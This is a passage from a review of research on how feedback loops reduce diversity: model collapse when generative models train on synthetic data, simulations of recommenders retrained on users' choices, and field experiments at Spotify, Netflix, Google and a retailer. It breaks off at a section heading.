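
How quickly the model improves is another matter. For the estimated mean, Turgeman and Tirer derive how much more data it takes to halve the squared error:

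| Synthetic share of each batch | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10¹⁵ times |

Although a 1% share of real data prevents collapse in theory, it is thus nearly useless in practice. This may explain why small fixed shares of real data have not been enough to stop collapse, as *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports. Identifying the synthetic items would help most when they make up most of the data. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that with a million items, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, discarding every synthetic item would reduce the squared error of the estimated mean about a thousandfold.

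Errors from earlier generations also fade faster with more fresh data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. In each generation, a share $f$ of the training data is fresh and the previous model generates the rest. When the errors are small, an error from $m$ generations ago shrinks to $(1-f)^{2m}$ of its original size. If every generation adds the same error, the total settles at roughly 5.3 times that amount with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%.

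Their simulation with clusters of points in ten dimensions followed this pattern over 20 generations. The output was stable with 90% fresh data and degraded moderately with 50%. With 10%, the points gradually spread out, so drift away from the real data doesn't always reduce variety. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation, or stopping the removal of noise slightly early, is enough to cause drift even without a shortage of data.

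### From new images to copies

Variance can miss an important kind of narrowing, in which a model copies its training images instead of producing new ones. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sets of 1,024 to 32,768 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, replacing the set with generated images in every round. They measured the distance from each generated image to the most similar image in that round's training set. Models trained on the smallest set copied from the start, while those trained on the largest set produced new images at first but could only copy after several rounds.

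The generated images had gathered into many tight clusters, but together they covered almost as wide a range as before. Shi and colleagues estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring images. It fell sharply and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of their measure of novelty, while variance was much more weakly linked to novelty. The correlation doesn't prove that falling entropy causes copying, but choosing training images to keep entropy high also slowed the shift towards copying.

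Counting the outputs in each category can also hide a loss of diversity. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ran a recursive training loop on pictures of clothing in which bags were a minority, and added random disturbances to some of the generated data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The total hid this loss because the disturbances had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the bag category, while scattering the real bags away from their centre.

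### Filtering against an incomplete reference

Developers can reduce errors by filtering a model's output before training on it, but the result depends on the data they compare the output with. Suppose that 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, and that a hospital that treats mainly adults keeps the synthetic records most similar to its own. If the filter keeps 50% of the adults' records and 5% of the children's, the children's share falls from 10% to 1.1% after one round and to 0.1% after a second.

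The average error may not show this. If the model's error falls from 1.0 to 0.9 on adults and rises from 1.0 to 1.9 on children, the average over all patients can remain 1.0. The hospital's own tests would even show an improvement, because they include few children.

Qiao and colleagues prove that such a filter can undo the protection that accumulating data gives. In their Gaussian model, selecting the items closest to a fixed target drives the variance to zero even when all earlier data stay in the pool. The distance between the model and the real data settles at a finite value, so this would not count as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited error.

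Filtering reduces variance much more than random sampling does. If a filter keeps the half of each batch closest to the true mean, the selected numbers have only 14% of the batch's variance. With this filter, accumulation only delays collapse, and after 100 generations about 2% of the original variance is left, compared with 98% without the filter.

Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records. This approach reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments. A shared reference can protect only the groups that appear in at least one institution's records.

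### Models that train on each other

The web contains the output of many models, and developers also train models directly on another model's answers, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) represent this as a network in which each model learns from its own real data and from the output of certain other models, with a weight for each connection.

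If two models whose real data average 0 and 10 each train half on their own data and half on the other's latest output, their averages settle at 3.3 and 6.7. The difference between them shrinks from 10 to 3.3, even though both keep all their real data. Wei and colleagues prove a general upper limit on how different the models can remain, and this limit depends on the pattern of connections between them. In ecologists' terms, beta diversity (between models) falls. Alpha diversity (within each model) may rise, because each model now draws on two sources.

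Connections between models can also make the whole network unstable. An error in one model passes to the models that learn from it and may return to the first model. Wei and colleagues prove that small errors die out if a certain measure is below one. The measure combines how strongly each model amplifies errors with how the models are connected. The guarantee fails if errors grow, on average, at each step around any cycle of models. The theorem assumes that the network has a state of balance and covers only small departures from it.

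### Laboratory loops and actual training

Most laboratory experiments that repeatedly train models on model-written data use small models and little data. Many discard the original data, and few check what the models wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast these experiments with Meta's Llama models, whose three generations were trained on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Developers also keep their old data and have become better at filtering. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how fast.

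Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, tried to make the loop more realistic. They started from pretrained Llama and Gemma models and added the same amount of new human text at every stage, while the latest model rewrote all the earlier text. The human-written share of the training data therefore fell from 100% to about a sixth over six stages. Collapse did not appear reliably with fewer than six stages. The test was still harsher than normal practice, in which the original text remains available. When training ignored tokens that the model predicted with high confidence, the model tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

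Developers also produce much synthetic training data deliberately. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of large-scale training and found that model-rephrased versions of existing documents could speed up learning considerably, while textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse. Rephrasing keeps the content of a human document, so it adds information that a closed loop lacks. Automatic checks of mathematics and code also add such information.

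None of these experiments measures how much of the leading developers' training data comes from models. By Turgeman and Tirer's rates, learning would slow only slightly if 50% of the data were synthetic, but would nearly stop at 99%. The human share is also hard to define, because people now write with the help of models, which may make their text less diverse as well.

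## Simulations of recommenders retrained on their users' choices

Recommenders also learn partly from their own earlier output, but only from the suggestions that people accept. Researchers can rarely follow this loop on a real service, because platforms keep their data private and field tests are usually too short to include many rounds of retraining. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) say that they simulated the loop because they lacked access to a working platform. A simulation can also be run over the same period without recommendations, which provides a baseline that no platform can observe. But researchers have to write a rule for how the simulated users choose.

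### Early simulations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users who each chose one item per step and never chose the same item twice. Ten new items appeared at every step. Users considered both an item's apparent value and its place in the recommended list, so an item in tenth place had to look about six times as good as the first to be chosen over it.

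Chaney and colleagues measured how much two users' choices overlapped, and compared it with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With retraining at every step, the overlap rose above the ideal level under every system except random recommendation, without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents software for such simulations, replicated the study and also found much more homogenisation with repeated training.

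The result depends partly on which users are compared. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user that the recommender's own model currently rated most similar. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) changed one line of code to pair users by their true tastes instead, and two of the recommenders then made behaviour less uniform than the ideal recommender did. However, Chaney and colleagues had also compared random pairs of users, and among these pairs every recommender except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal recommender. Their finding about the whole population therefore does not depend on the disputed pairing.

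Mansoury and colleagues started from real film ratings by 6,040 people and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. Simulated users picked films only from their recommended lists. The recommended films became more popular on average, and a smaller share of the catalogue was recommended to anyone. The genre profiles of men and women also converged. Women, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their original profiles than men did. Some change was inevitable because users could add only recommended films to their profiles. The study also had no run without recommendations to show how far the profiles would have moved anyway.

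*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulated users with and without recommendations. Each user chose 20 of 200 items and learned about similar items from each choice. Suppose a user expects a value of 0 from every item and first tries one worth 0.5. If the correlation between neighbouring items is 0.5, the user now expects 0.25 from the nearest items and 0.125 from those two places away, and so keeps choosing nearby items. Users' choices narrowed in this way without any recommendations. Recommendations widened the range of items each user consumed by giving information about good items elsewhere, but they made users more alike because everyone learned about the same good items.

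### The adoption-rate model

Barlacchi's study of February 2026 is more realistic in several ways. It uses records of repeated consumption instead of one-off ratings, retrains the recommenders regularly and lets users ignore them. The Amazon data cover 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, which seem to be product categories, such as coffee, instead of individual products. The data from the music service Last.fm cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. After six months of real records, which serve to set up the recommenders, the simulation runs for 24 months:

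1. On each simulated day, every user makes as many choices as in the real records for that day.
2. For each choice, there is a probability $\eta$, the adoption rate, that the user takes one of 20 recommended items. Items with higher scores are more likely.
3. Otherwise the user chooses alone from a list of candidates. Of these, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are random items that the user has never tried.
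4. At the end of each month, the software adds the new choices to the data and retrains the recommender.

Barlacchi tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, running each combination five times. The study measures individual diversity with the Gini coefficient of how often a user has consumed each item in their history, averaged over users. A higher value means less even consumption. For aggregate diversity, the study uses the Gini coefficient across all items. User similarity is the average Jaccard index, the number of items two users share divided by the number at least one of them has consumed.

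### Results at the end of a run

The table shows how the outcomes after 24 months changed as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | Fell moderately under some recommenders, rose and then fell slightly under others | Fell sharply under all eight |
| Gini across items | Rose under most, at the extreme from 0.71 to 0.95 | Changed little |
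| User similarity | More than doubled under three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15% |

SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items, was the most extreme case on Amazon. In one sample of items, coffee had 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer. ItemKNN, an older method that suggests items often consumed together with those a user already has, also shifted some demand to niche items. On Last.fm, it produced the largest gain in individual diversity and slightly reduced similarity between users.

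A lower individual Gini coefficient does not always mean that people discovered more items. Under SpectralCF, the most popular items on Last.fm gained plays but almost no new listeners. Barlacchi interprets this more even listening as people redistributing their attention among items they already knew.

### Change over time at a fixed adoption rate

Barlacchi also tracked the results at each adoption rate month by month. The individual Gini coefficient rose throughout the 24 months at every rate and on both datasets, and the trend was similar across recommenders. It started lower when adoption was higher. The Gini coefficient across items also rose, but more and more slowly. Similarity between Amazon shoppers increased markedly, while similarity between Last.fm listeners fell very slightly.

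Invented numbers show how the two comparisons fit together:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At the end of the simulation, people who follow every recommendation spread their consumption more evenly than people who follow none, but less evenly than they themselves did at the start. Barlacchi therefore calls the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory and attributes the decline over time to the feedback loop.

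The runs with an adoption rate of 0 count against this attribution, because individual diversity falls in them too, even though nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender can't affect the data. Finding the effect of recommendations requires comparing runs with and without them on the same date. In that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption on Last.fm more even and made total demand on Amazon more concentrated. The trend over time shows only whether people's consumption became more or less even than before.

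Part of the trend may also be an artefact of the measure. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month, plus one product they have never bought before. After two months, the purchase counts are 2, 1 and 1, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17. After 24 months, they are 24 for coffee and 1 for each of 24 other products, which gives 0.46. The shopper's habits have not changed, and the effective number of products in their history has risen from 2.8 to 9.8. The Gini coefficient rises because it is computed over the whole history and leaves out products the shopper has never bought. Computing it separately for each month would avoid this.

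### The October 2025 version

Four months earlier, Barlacchi and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion about individual diversity in a version of the study that used only Amazon data, covering 2,191 shoppers and 1,561 product categories. At full adoption, the individual Gini coefficient at the end of the run was 11% to 35% lower than without recommendations, depending on the recommender. They concluded that the loop broadens individual purchases but concentrates total demand. They tracked user similarity over time for two recommenders, but reported individual diversity only at the end of the run.

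The results for Amazon also differ in size. In February, the individual effect was mild and its sign varied. The later study used a different selection of shoppers, some different recommenders and a longer period of past data for retraining, so it is unclear which change weakened the effect.

In both versions, homogenisation depended heavily on the recommender. In October, user similarity rose by 110% under LightGCN, which at full adoption recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Similarity fell by 33% under NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven systems. A more accurate recommender did not narrow consumption faster here, although the simulation of a user with degenerating interests suggested that it would.

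### The choice rule

The narrowing without recommendations probably comes in part from the rule for independent choices. Apart from a small bonus for rare items and some random noise, the probability that user $u$ picks item $i$ from the list of candidates is proportional to

$$(1+s_i)^{G_u/\tau_u}$$

Here $s_i$ is the item's total consumption so far, $G_u$ is the user's own Gini coefficient and $\tau_u$ reflects how readily the user tried new items in the real data. If $G_u$ equals $\tau_u$, the choice is proportional to past popularity, as in Pólya's urn. If $G_u$ is twice $\tau_u$, the rule resembles the squared version, in which one item takes over. As a user's history becomes less even, $G_u$ rises and the user becomes more likely to choose popular items. This feedback loop is part of the choice rule, so it operates even when nobody sees a recommendation.

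The formula also has no lasting term for how well an item suits a particular person. Personal taste enters only through the past favourites among the candidates. The concentration of Amazon purchases at high adoption depends less on the formula, because users never apply it at an adoption rate of 1. But the size of the increase still depends on it, because the baseline is the run in which users always apply it.

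Hazrati and Ricci wrote in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* that nobody had shown any of the proposed choice rules to produce choices close to real ones. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the choice rule with a language model. For each simulated user, the model received a profile based on a real customer's Amazon history and picked one of five recommended products in each of 15 rounds. They retrained the recommender after every round. The study simulated 4,905 users for office products and 19,412 for toys.

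Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, which score every item, with two generative ones. A generative recommender gives each item a short sequence of codes and writes out the codes one at a time, as a language model writes words. The overlap in the table is the average Jaccard index between the lists that two users saw:

| Recommender | Overlap at the end, office products | Overlap at the end, toys | Gini across toys, first round | Gini across toys, last round |
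|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Recommendations became more concentrated under all four systems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the generative ones are generally less prone to narrowing, which fits the results for office products. For toys, however, OneRec ended with the highest overlap, and both generative systems spread their recommendations less evenly than the conventional ones. TIGER's internal codes also became more concentrated. For office products, its ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last.

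Simulating users with a language model may not be more realistic than simulating them with a formula. Yang and colleagues did not check the simulated choices against real ones, and they ran each setting only once. Every user had to accept one of the five products, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without recommendations. Jang and colleagues' survey test showed how poorly simulated personas can reproduce the spread of answers in a real population.

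### Catalogue, exploration and sample

Barlacchi's simulations add no new products or artists during the two years. In the mathematical model of degenerate feedback loops, a growing catalogue could keep interests from drifting without limit, so new releases might slow the decline in individual diversity. New releases do not seem to prevent homogenisation between users, since Chaney and colleagues found it in a catalogue that grew at every step. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon also added items in every round in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024). Their recommenders based on past consumption made users' average tastes more alike but barely changed the range of genres each person consumed.

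None of Barlacchi's eight recommenders explores deliberately. Other simulations suggest that a different recommendation policy could change the results. When Anwar and colleagues recommended the most popular items within each genre, instead of the most popular overall, each user's consumption became more varied, though users still became more alike. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulated the opinions of 100 users, rather than their consumption, and found that occasional recommendations that differed from a user's current opinion kept opinions away from the extremes.

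*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares a recommender that learns from responses to its own suggestions with one that learns from responses to randomly chosen items. The feedback loop increased homogenisation in some settings, but in another the recommender trained on random data made users more alike than the feedback loop did.

The small samples mainly limit what can be concluded about people in general. Barlacchi kept only users with regular activity, and the Amazon shoppers had all volunteered their purchase histories. In the October version, recommendations hardly changed the individual diversity of the 10% of shoppers who bought least, so the average effect could be smaller on a service with many occasional users. Each simulation was run five times on the same 366 listeners, so the variation between runs reflects chance in the simulation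 and does not show how the results would differ for other listeners.

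## Field experiments and usage records from working recommenders

A field experiment on a working service measures what real users choose, whereas a simulation relies on researchers' assumptions about how people choose. The company randomly assigns users to different versions of its recommender and compares what each group consumes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between them almost certainly comes from the recommender. How to interpret the difference depends on what the comparison group saw. A recommender may spread demand more widely than a bestseller list would, but less widely than users would without any suggestions.

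### Personalised podcasts against popular ones

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019. It covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast in the app. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the ten based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The comparison group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

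Podcast streams per person were 28.90% higher with personalised suggestions. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast, and the share of people who streamed at least one rose from 4.8% to 6.5%.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of each person's streams over thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalised suggestions (0.55 instead of 0.62). The effective number of categories fell from about 1.9 to 1.7. This comparison is not strictly randomised, because the suggestions also changed who streamed, and the extra listeners may have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the reduction among people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and got 11.29%.

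Even after this correction, some of the fall could be due to the personalised podcasts having fewer category tags, which podcast makers choose themselves. A stream of a podcast with four tags counts as a quarter of a stream in each category, so that single stream gives an effective number of 4, while a stream of a podcast with one tag gives 1. This matters because people in the comparison group who streamed anything averaged only about 1.6 streams. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall is due to tagging.

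Aggregate diversity, which rose 5.96%, measures how far each person's mix of categories lies from the group's average mix. These differences between people can grow while total demand for each category stays the same. In a separate result on total demand, the Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most streamed podcasts was 0.642 with personalised suggestions and 0.692 without. The lower concentration with personalised suggestions is unsurprising, since everyone in the comparison group with the same gender, age group and country saw the same ten podcasts.

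The suggestions also affected listening that people started elsewhere in the app, where streams rose by 10.47% and entropy was 3.31% lower. When the two weeks ended, Spotify removed the shelf and the differences quickly shrank. In late May it gave the personalised shelf to everyone, so the later months are not a clean test of lasting effects. Spotify also never updated the suggestions during the experiment, so no feedback loop could develop.

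### Product recommendations against none

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, compared shoppers who were shown recommendations with shoppers who were not. Their data cover 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer during two weeks in August 2013. On each product page, roughly a tenth of the visitors saw a panel of items that people who viewed the product had also viewed. Another tenth saw a panel based on what people had bought together, and the rest saw no panel. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in many customers' behaviour and needs no description of the products.

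Visitors shown either panel bought about 5% more items per person. Their purchases were also more concentrated. The Gini coefficient across product subcategories was higher with either panel than with neither, and highest with the panel based on purchases.

Niche products nevertheless sold more than they did without recommendations. They lost market share because sales of popular products grew by a larger percentage. In an invented example, if sales of popular products rise from 900 to 990 and sales of niche products from 100 to 105, the niche sellers earn more while their share falls from 10% to 9.6%. The same result could therefore look good to a maker of niche products and bad to an economist who studies concentration.

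Lee and Hosanagar found no clear narrowing of what individuals bought. They attribute this to the panels leading people to new products, but similar people to the same ones. Their measure of individual diversity was blunt, though, because it was a Gini coefficient over all 963 subcategories, including those from which the person bought nothing. A shopper who bought from one subcategory scores 0.9990, and one who bought equally from two scores 0.9979. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many subcategories a person bought from, and the great majority of buyers bought a single item.

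The retailer retrained the system every three days, so a feedback loop could have developed. But the training data came from the whole website, where more than three quarters of visitors saw no panel. A full launch would have fed far more recommended purchases back into the system.

Personalisation spread total demand in the podcast study, whereas recommendations concentrated it in the retail study. The different comparison groups can explain much of this. The podcast study compared personalised recommendations with a popularity list, which pushes everyone towards the same few items, so almost any personalised list will look varied beside it. The retail study's comparison group had no recommendation panel and found products by searching and browsing, which scatters purchases more. Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in the algorithms and the measures. They studied categories of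 content, while Lee and Hosanagar studied sales. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient across individual podcasts fell too.

### What listening records show about cause

Records of ordinary use are much larger than experiments. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They classed plays as user-driven if they came from searches, people's own collections or other users' playlists, and as algorithm-driven if they came from personalised playlists, curated playlists or radio stations that the software builds around one song.

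Their diversity score takes the similarity of songs into account. An embedding places songs close together if they often appear in the same playlists. If a person played song $j$ a total of $w_j$ times, $s_j$ is the song's embedding and $\mu$ is the average embedding of all the person's plays, the score is

$$GS = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A high score means narrow listening. Assuming embeddings of equal length, someone who plays two songs equally often scores about 0.97 if the songs have a similarity of 0.9 and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. Entropy would be the same in both cases.

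User-driven listening was typically much more varied than algorithm-driven listening. People whose listening became more varied over time tended to do so by moving away from algorithm-driven listening. Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service.

Listeners chose when to use the algorithms, so none of these patterns establishes that the algorithms narrowed anyone's listening. Someone might start a radio station while cooking, when any calm music will do, and search for particular songs before a party. The station would then be less varied than the searches even if it had no effect on the person's tastes. Comparing two kinds of listening by the same person removes differences between people but not between occasions. The changes over time have the same problem, since a new interest in jazz could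 lead someone both to search more and to listen more widely.

Narrow tastes may lead people to rely on recommendations, rather than result from them. In a randomised experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations worked better for people with narrow tastes, which gives such people more reason to use them. A love of music could also explain both varied listening and loyalty to the service. The podcast experiment offers some evidence that personalisation narrows individual listening, but only compared with a popularity list and only for people new to podcasts.

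### An improving recommender against a frozen one

Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure how much the newer one has improved. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed one such test, with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The engineers changed the design and training of the ranking model, gave new weights to actions such as plays and ratings, built specialised rankers for parts of the app, and updated the data the models use. They did not target titles of any particular popularity.

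Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by number of plays into the top 5% ("superstars"), the next 45% ("middle-tail") and the bottom half ("long-tail"). With the improving system, both recommendations and plays moved from superstars to middle-tail titles, while the long tail's share hardly changed. Within the top 5%, the most popular titles lost the most.

To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares of all titles. It has the same formula as the collision probability, so one divided by the HHI is another kind of effective number. The changes relative to the frozen system were:

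| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The effective number of recommended titles thus rose by about 6%, but the effective number of played titles rose by only 1.2%. Plays probably changed less because viewers can still search for a hit or continue a series. The number of different titles per person also rose, which suggests that individual viewing became slightly broader, although this count does not show how evenly people divided their time among titles.

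The effects are small partly because they reflect only two months of engineering. Netflix researchers estimate that returning to the type of algorithm used ten years earlier would cut days with a play by 4%, about twenty times the gain in this test.

More variety may not benefit people if they dislike the new titles. Under the improved system, the number of titles that a person watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings rose by 0.57%. Both fell slightly as a share of the titles people started. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the system led people to start more titles than they otherwise would have, and people tend to like titles less the more of them they start. After a statistical adjustment for this, it was still unclear whether the new titles suited people better or worse.

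### The popularity default

To explain the shift, Aridor and colleagues use a model in which a weak recommender falls back on popular titles. Every title has an average appeal $\mu_j$, which the system knows. Each viewer $i$ also likes the title more or less than average, and about this the system has only a noisy signal $\eta_{ij}$. The system scores the title as

$$\mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

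Here $\delta$ is the quality of the technology, $\lambda_j$ is the amount of data on the title and $\sigma^2$ measures how much tastes vary. The weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 when there is little data or the algorithm is poor. The score is then close to the title's average appeal, so the system recommends the most popular title to everyone.

An invented example shows who gains as the technology improves. Let a superstar have an average appeal of 1, a middle-tail title 0.5 and a long-tail title 0. Let $\sigma^2$ be 1 and $\lambda_j$ be 1 for the middle-tail title and 0.1 for the long-tail one. One viewer gives off a strong signal of 1.5 for the middle-tail title, another gives off the same signal for the long-tail title, and neither signals any special feeling about the superstar:

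| Technology $\delta$ | Superstar | Middle-tail title, for its fan | Long-tail title, for its fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

At the lowest quality, the system recommends the superstar to both fans. A fourfold improvement is enough for it to recommend the middle-tail title to the first fan, but matching the second fan takes a much larger improvement. A viewer who dislikes the superstar may watch nothing when the system recommends it, so better matches also raise total viewing.

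The experiment fits this account but is not a strong test of it. For their main predictions, Aridor and colleagues assume that improvements help the system identify more fans of middle-tail titles than of long-tail ones, which is close to assuming the result. In the version with noisy signals, this holds only for intermediate values of $\delta$, and they judge that Netflix is in that range without measuring it. They also treat the amount of data on each title as fixed. On a real service, titles recommended more often also collect more data, so the popularity default could reinforce itself, and so could a move away from it.

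Both groups in the experiment received recommendations, so it can't show whether Netflix viewing is more or less concentrated than it would be without them. Because it compares two systems over the same period, it also can't show whether viewing under either one narrowed over time. It lasted sixty days, much less than the two years over which simulated users' consumption became less even, though the gains in viewing held steady or grew from week to week. All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has a commercial interest in the finding that its improvements help both viewers and less famous titles.

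### One system against several baselines

Another study by Netflix researchers, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the baseline matters. The researchers fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of about two million American subscribers over 35 days. In the model, recommending a title increases its appeal by an amount that depends on where it appears on the screen. To check the model, they ran a randomised experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

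They then simulated what would happen if Netflix replaced its current system with simpler ones:

| Replacement | Viewing | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation is an older form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each title with a short list of numbers, then recommends the titles whose numbers best match the user's. The current system concentrates viewing slightly more than random suggestions do, but spreads it far more widely than either of the other two.

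The choice of measure matters almost as much. If everyone saw the most popular titles, the HHI would rise sharply while the Gini coefficient would hardly change. The HHI squares each title's share, so it depends mainly on the few biggest titles, whereas the Gini coefficient measures inequality across all 7,000 or so. A researcher who used only the Gini coefficient would conclude that a popularity list doesn't harm diversity.

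In the simulation, matrix factorisation concentrates viewing nearly as much as a popularity list does. This fits the retail experiment, where another older form of collaborative filtering concentrated sales. It suggests that studies disagree partly because they tested algorithms of different ages. The comparison may be unfair to matrix factorisation, because Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version. They also assumed that people would trust the simpler systems' suggestions as much as the current ones.

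The model may also help explain why middle-tail titles gain. Viewers who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who isn't. The effect of a recommendation on an average viewer accounted for only 6.8% of this difference. Another 51.3% arose because the system picks people who are more likely to watch anyway, and 41.9% because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation. This extra response was largest for moderately popular titles. Hits appeal to nearly everyone, so finding the right viewers helps less, and very niche titles may have too few potential viewers to find.

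### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit of exploration

The Netflix improvements mostly came from extracting more information from data the service already had, whereas exploration collects new data. Companies have found exploration hard to justify because standard tests often show no benefit or even a loss.

The standard test splits users at random and lets both groups draw on the same catalogue. Suppose a video service recommends 1,000 new videos to 5% of its users, and 20 turn out to be excellent. The system adds these users' reactions to the shared data and starts to recommend the 20 good videos to everybody. Both groups get this benefit, but only the 5% were shown the other 980 videos, so the difference between the groups reflects the drawbacks of exploration and not its benefit. In addition, 5% of users can provide only a few views of each new video in a very large catalogue, so the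 test gives the system little new information.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this on a Google short-video service with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the users. Each group of users sees only its own set of videos, so what the exploring group discovers doesn't reach the other group. The shares of users and videos have to match. For example, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, as thoroughly as all users would explore the whole catalogue. All videos from one creator go to the same group.

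In the main test, the comparison group had Google's usual recommender, which had no explicit exploration. The other group's recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video lost access to these places once it had collected a set number of positive reactions, and Su and colleagues counted only its reactions after that point. They call the videos that then pass a given threshold the discoverable corpus, or in plainer words the discoverable catalogue:

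| Positive reactions needed | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration thus also uncovered future hits that a greedy system would have missed. The gap in the seven-day figures widened during the test because creators in the exploration group produced more videos that found an audience. The counts do not show whether the successful videos differed from each other or how evenly views were spread across them, so they measure access to an audience more directly than they measure variety.

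The test added exploration to a system that had none, and the system without exploration had about a third fewer videos above the three-month thresholds. Su and colleagues did not measure what happens to users when a service stops exploring, but in a separate four-week test they hid a random part of the catalogue from each user, varying the part between users. The number of satisfied daily users, meaning those with at least one interaction that a model of survey answers rated as satisfying, fell significantly. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the discoverable catalogue.

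Su and colleagues combine the two tests and infer that exploration makes users more satisfied in the long run by enlarging the catalogue. This inference is weakened by the fact that the two tests changed the catalogue in different ways. Hiding videos at random removes some proven favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that a greedy system would have left undiscovered. The additions could help less than the removals hurt, and Su and colleagues note that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

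### The value of exploration data

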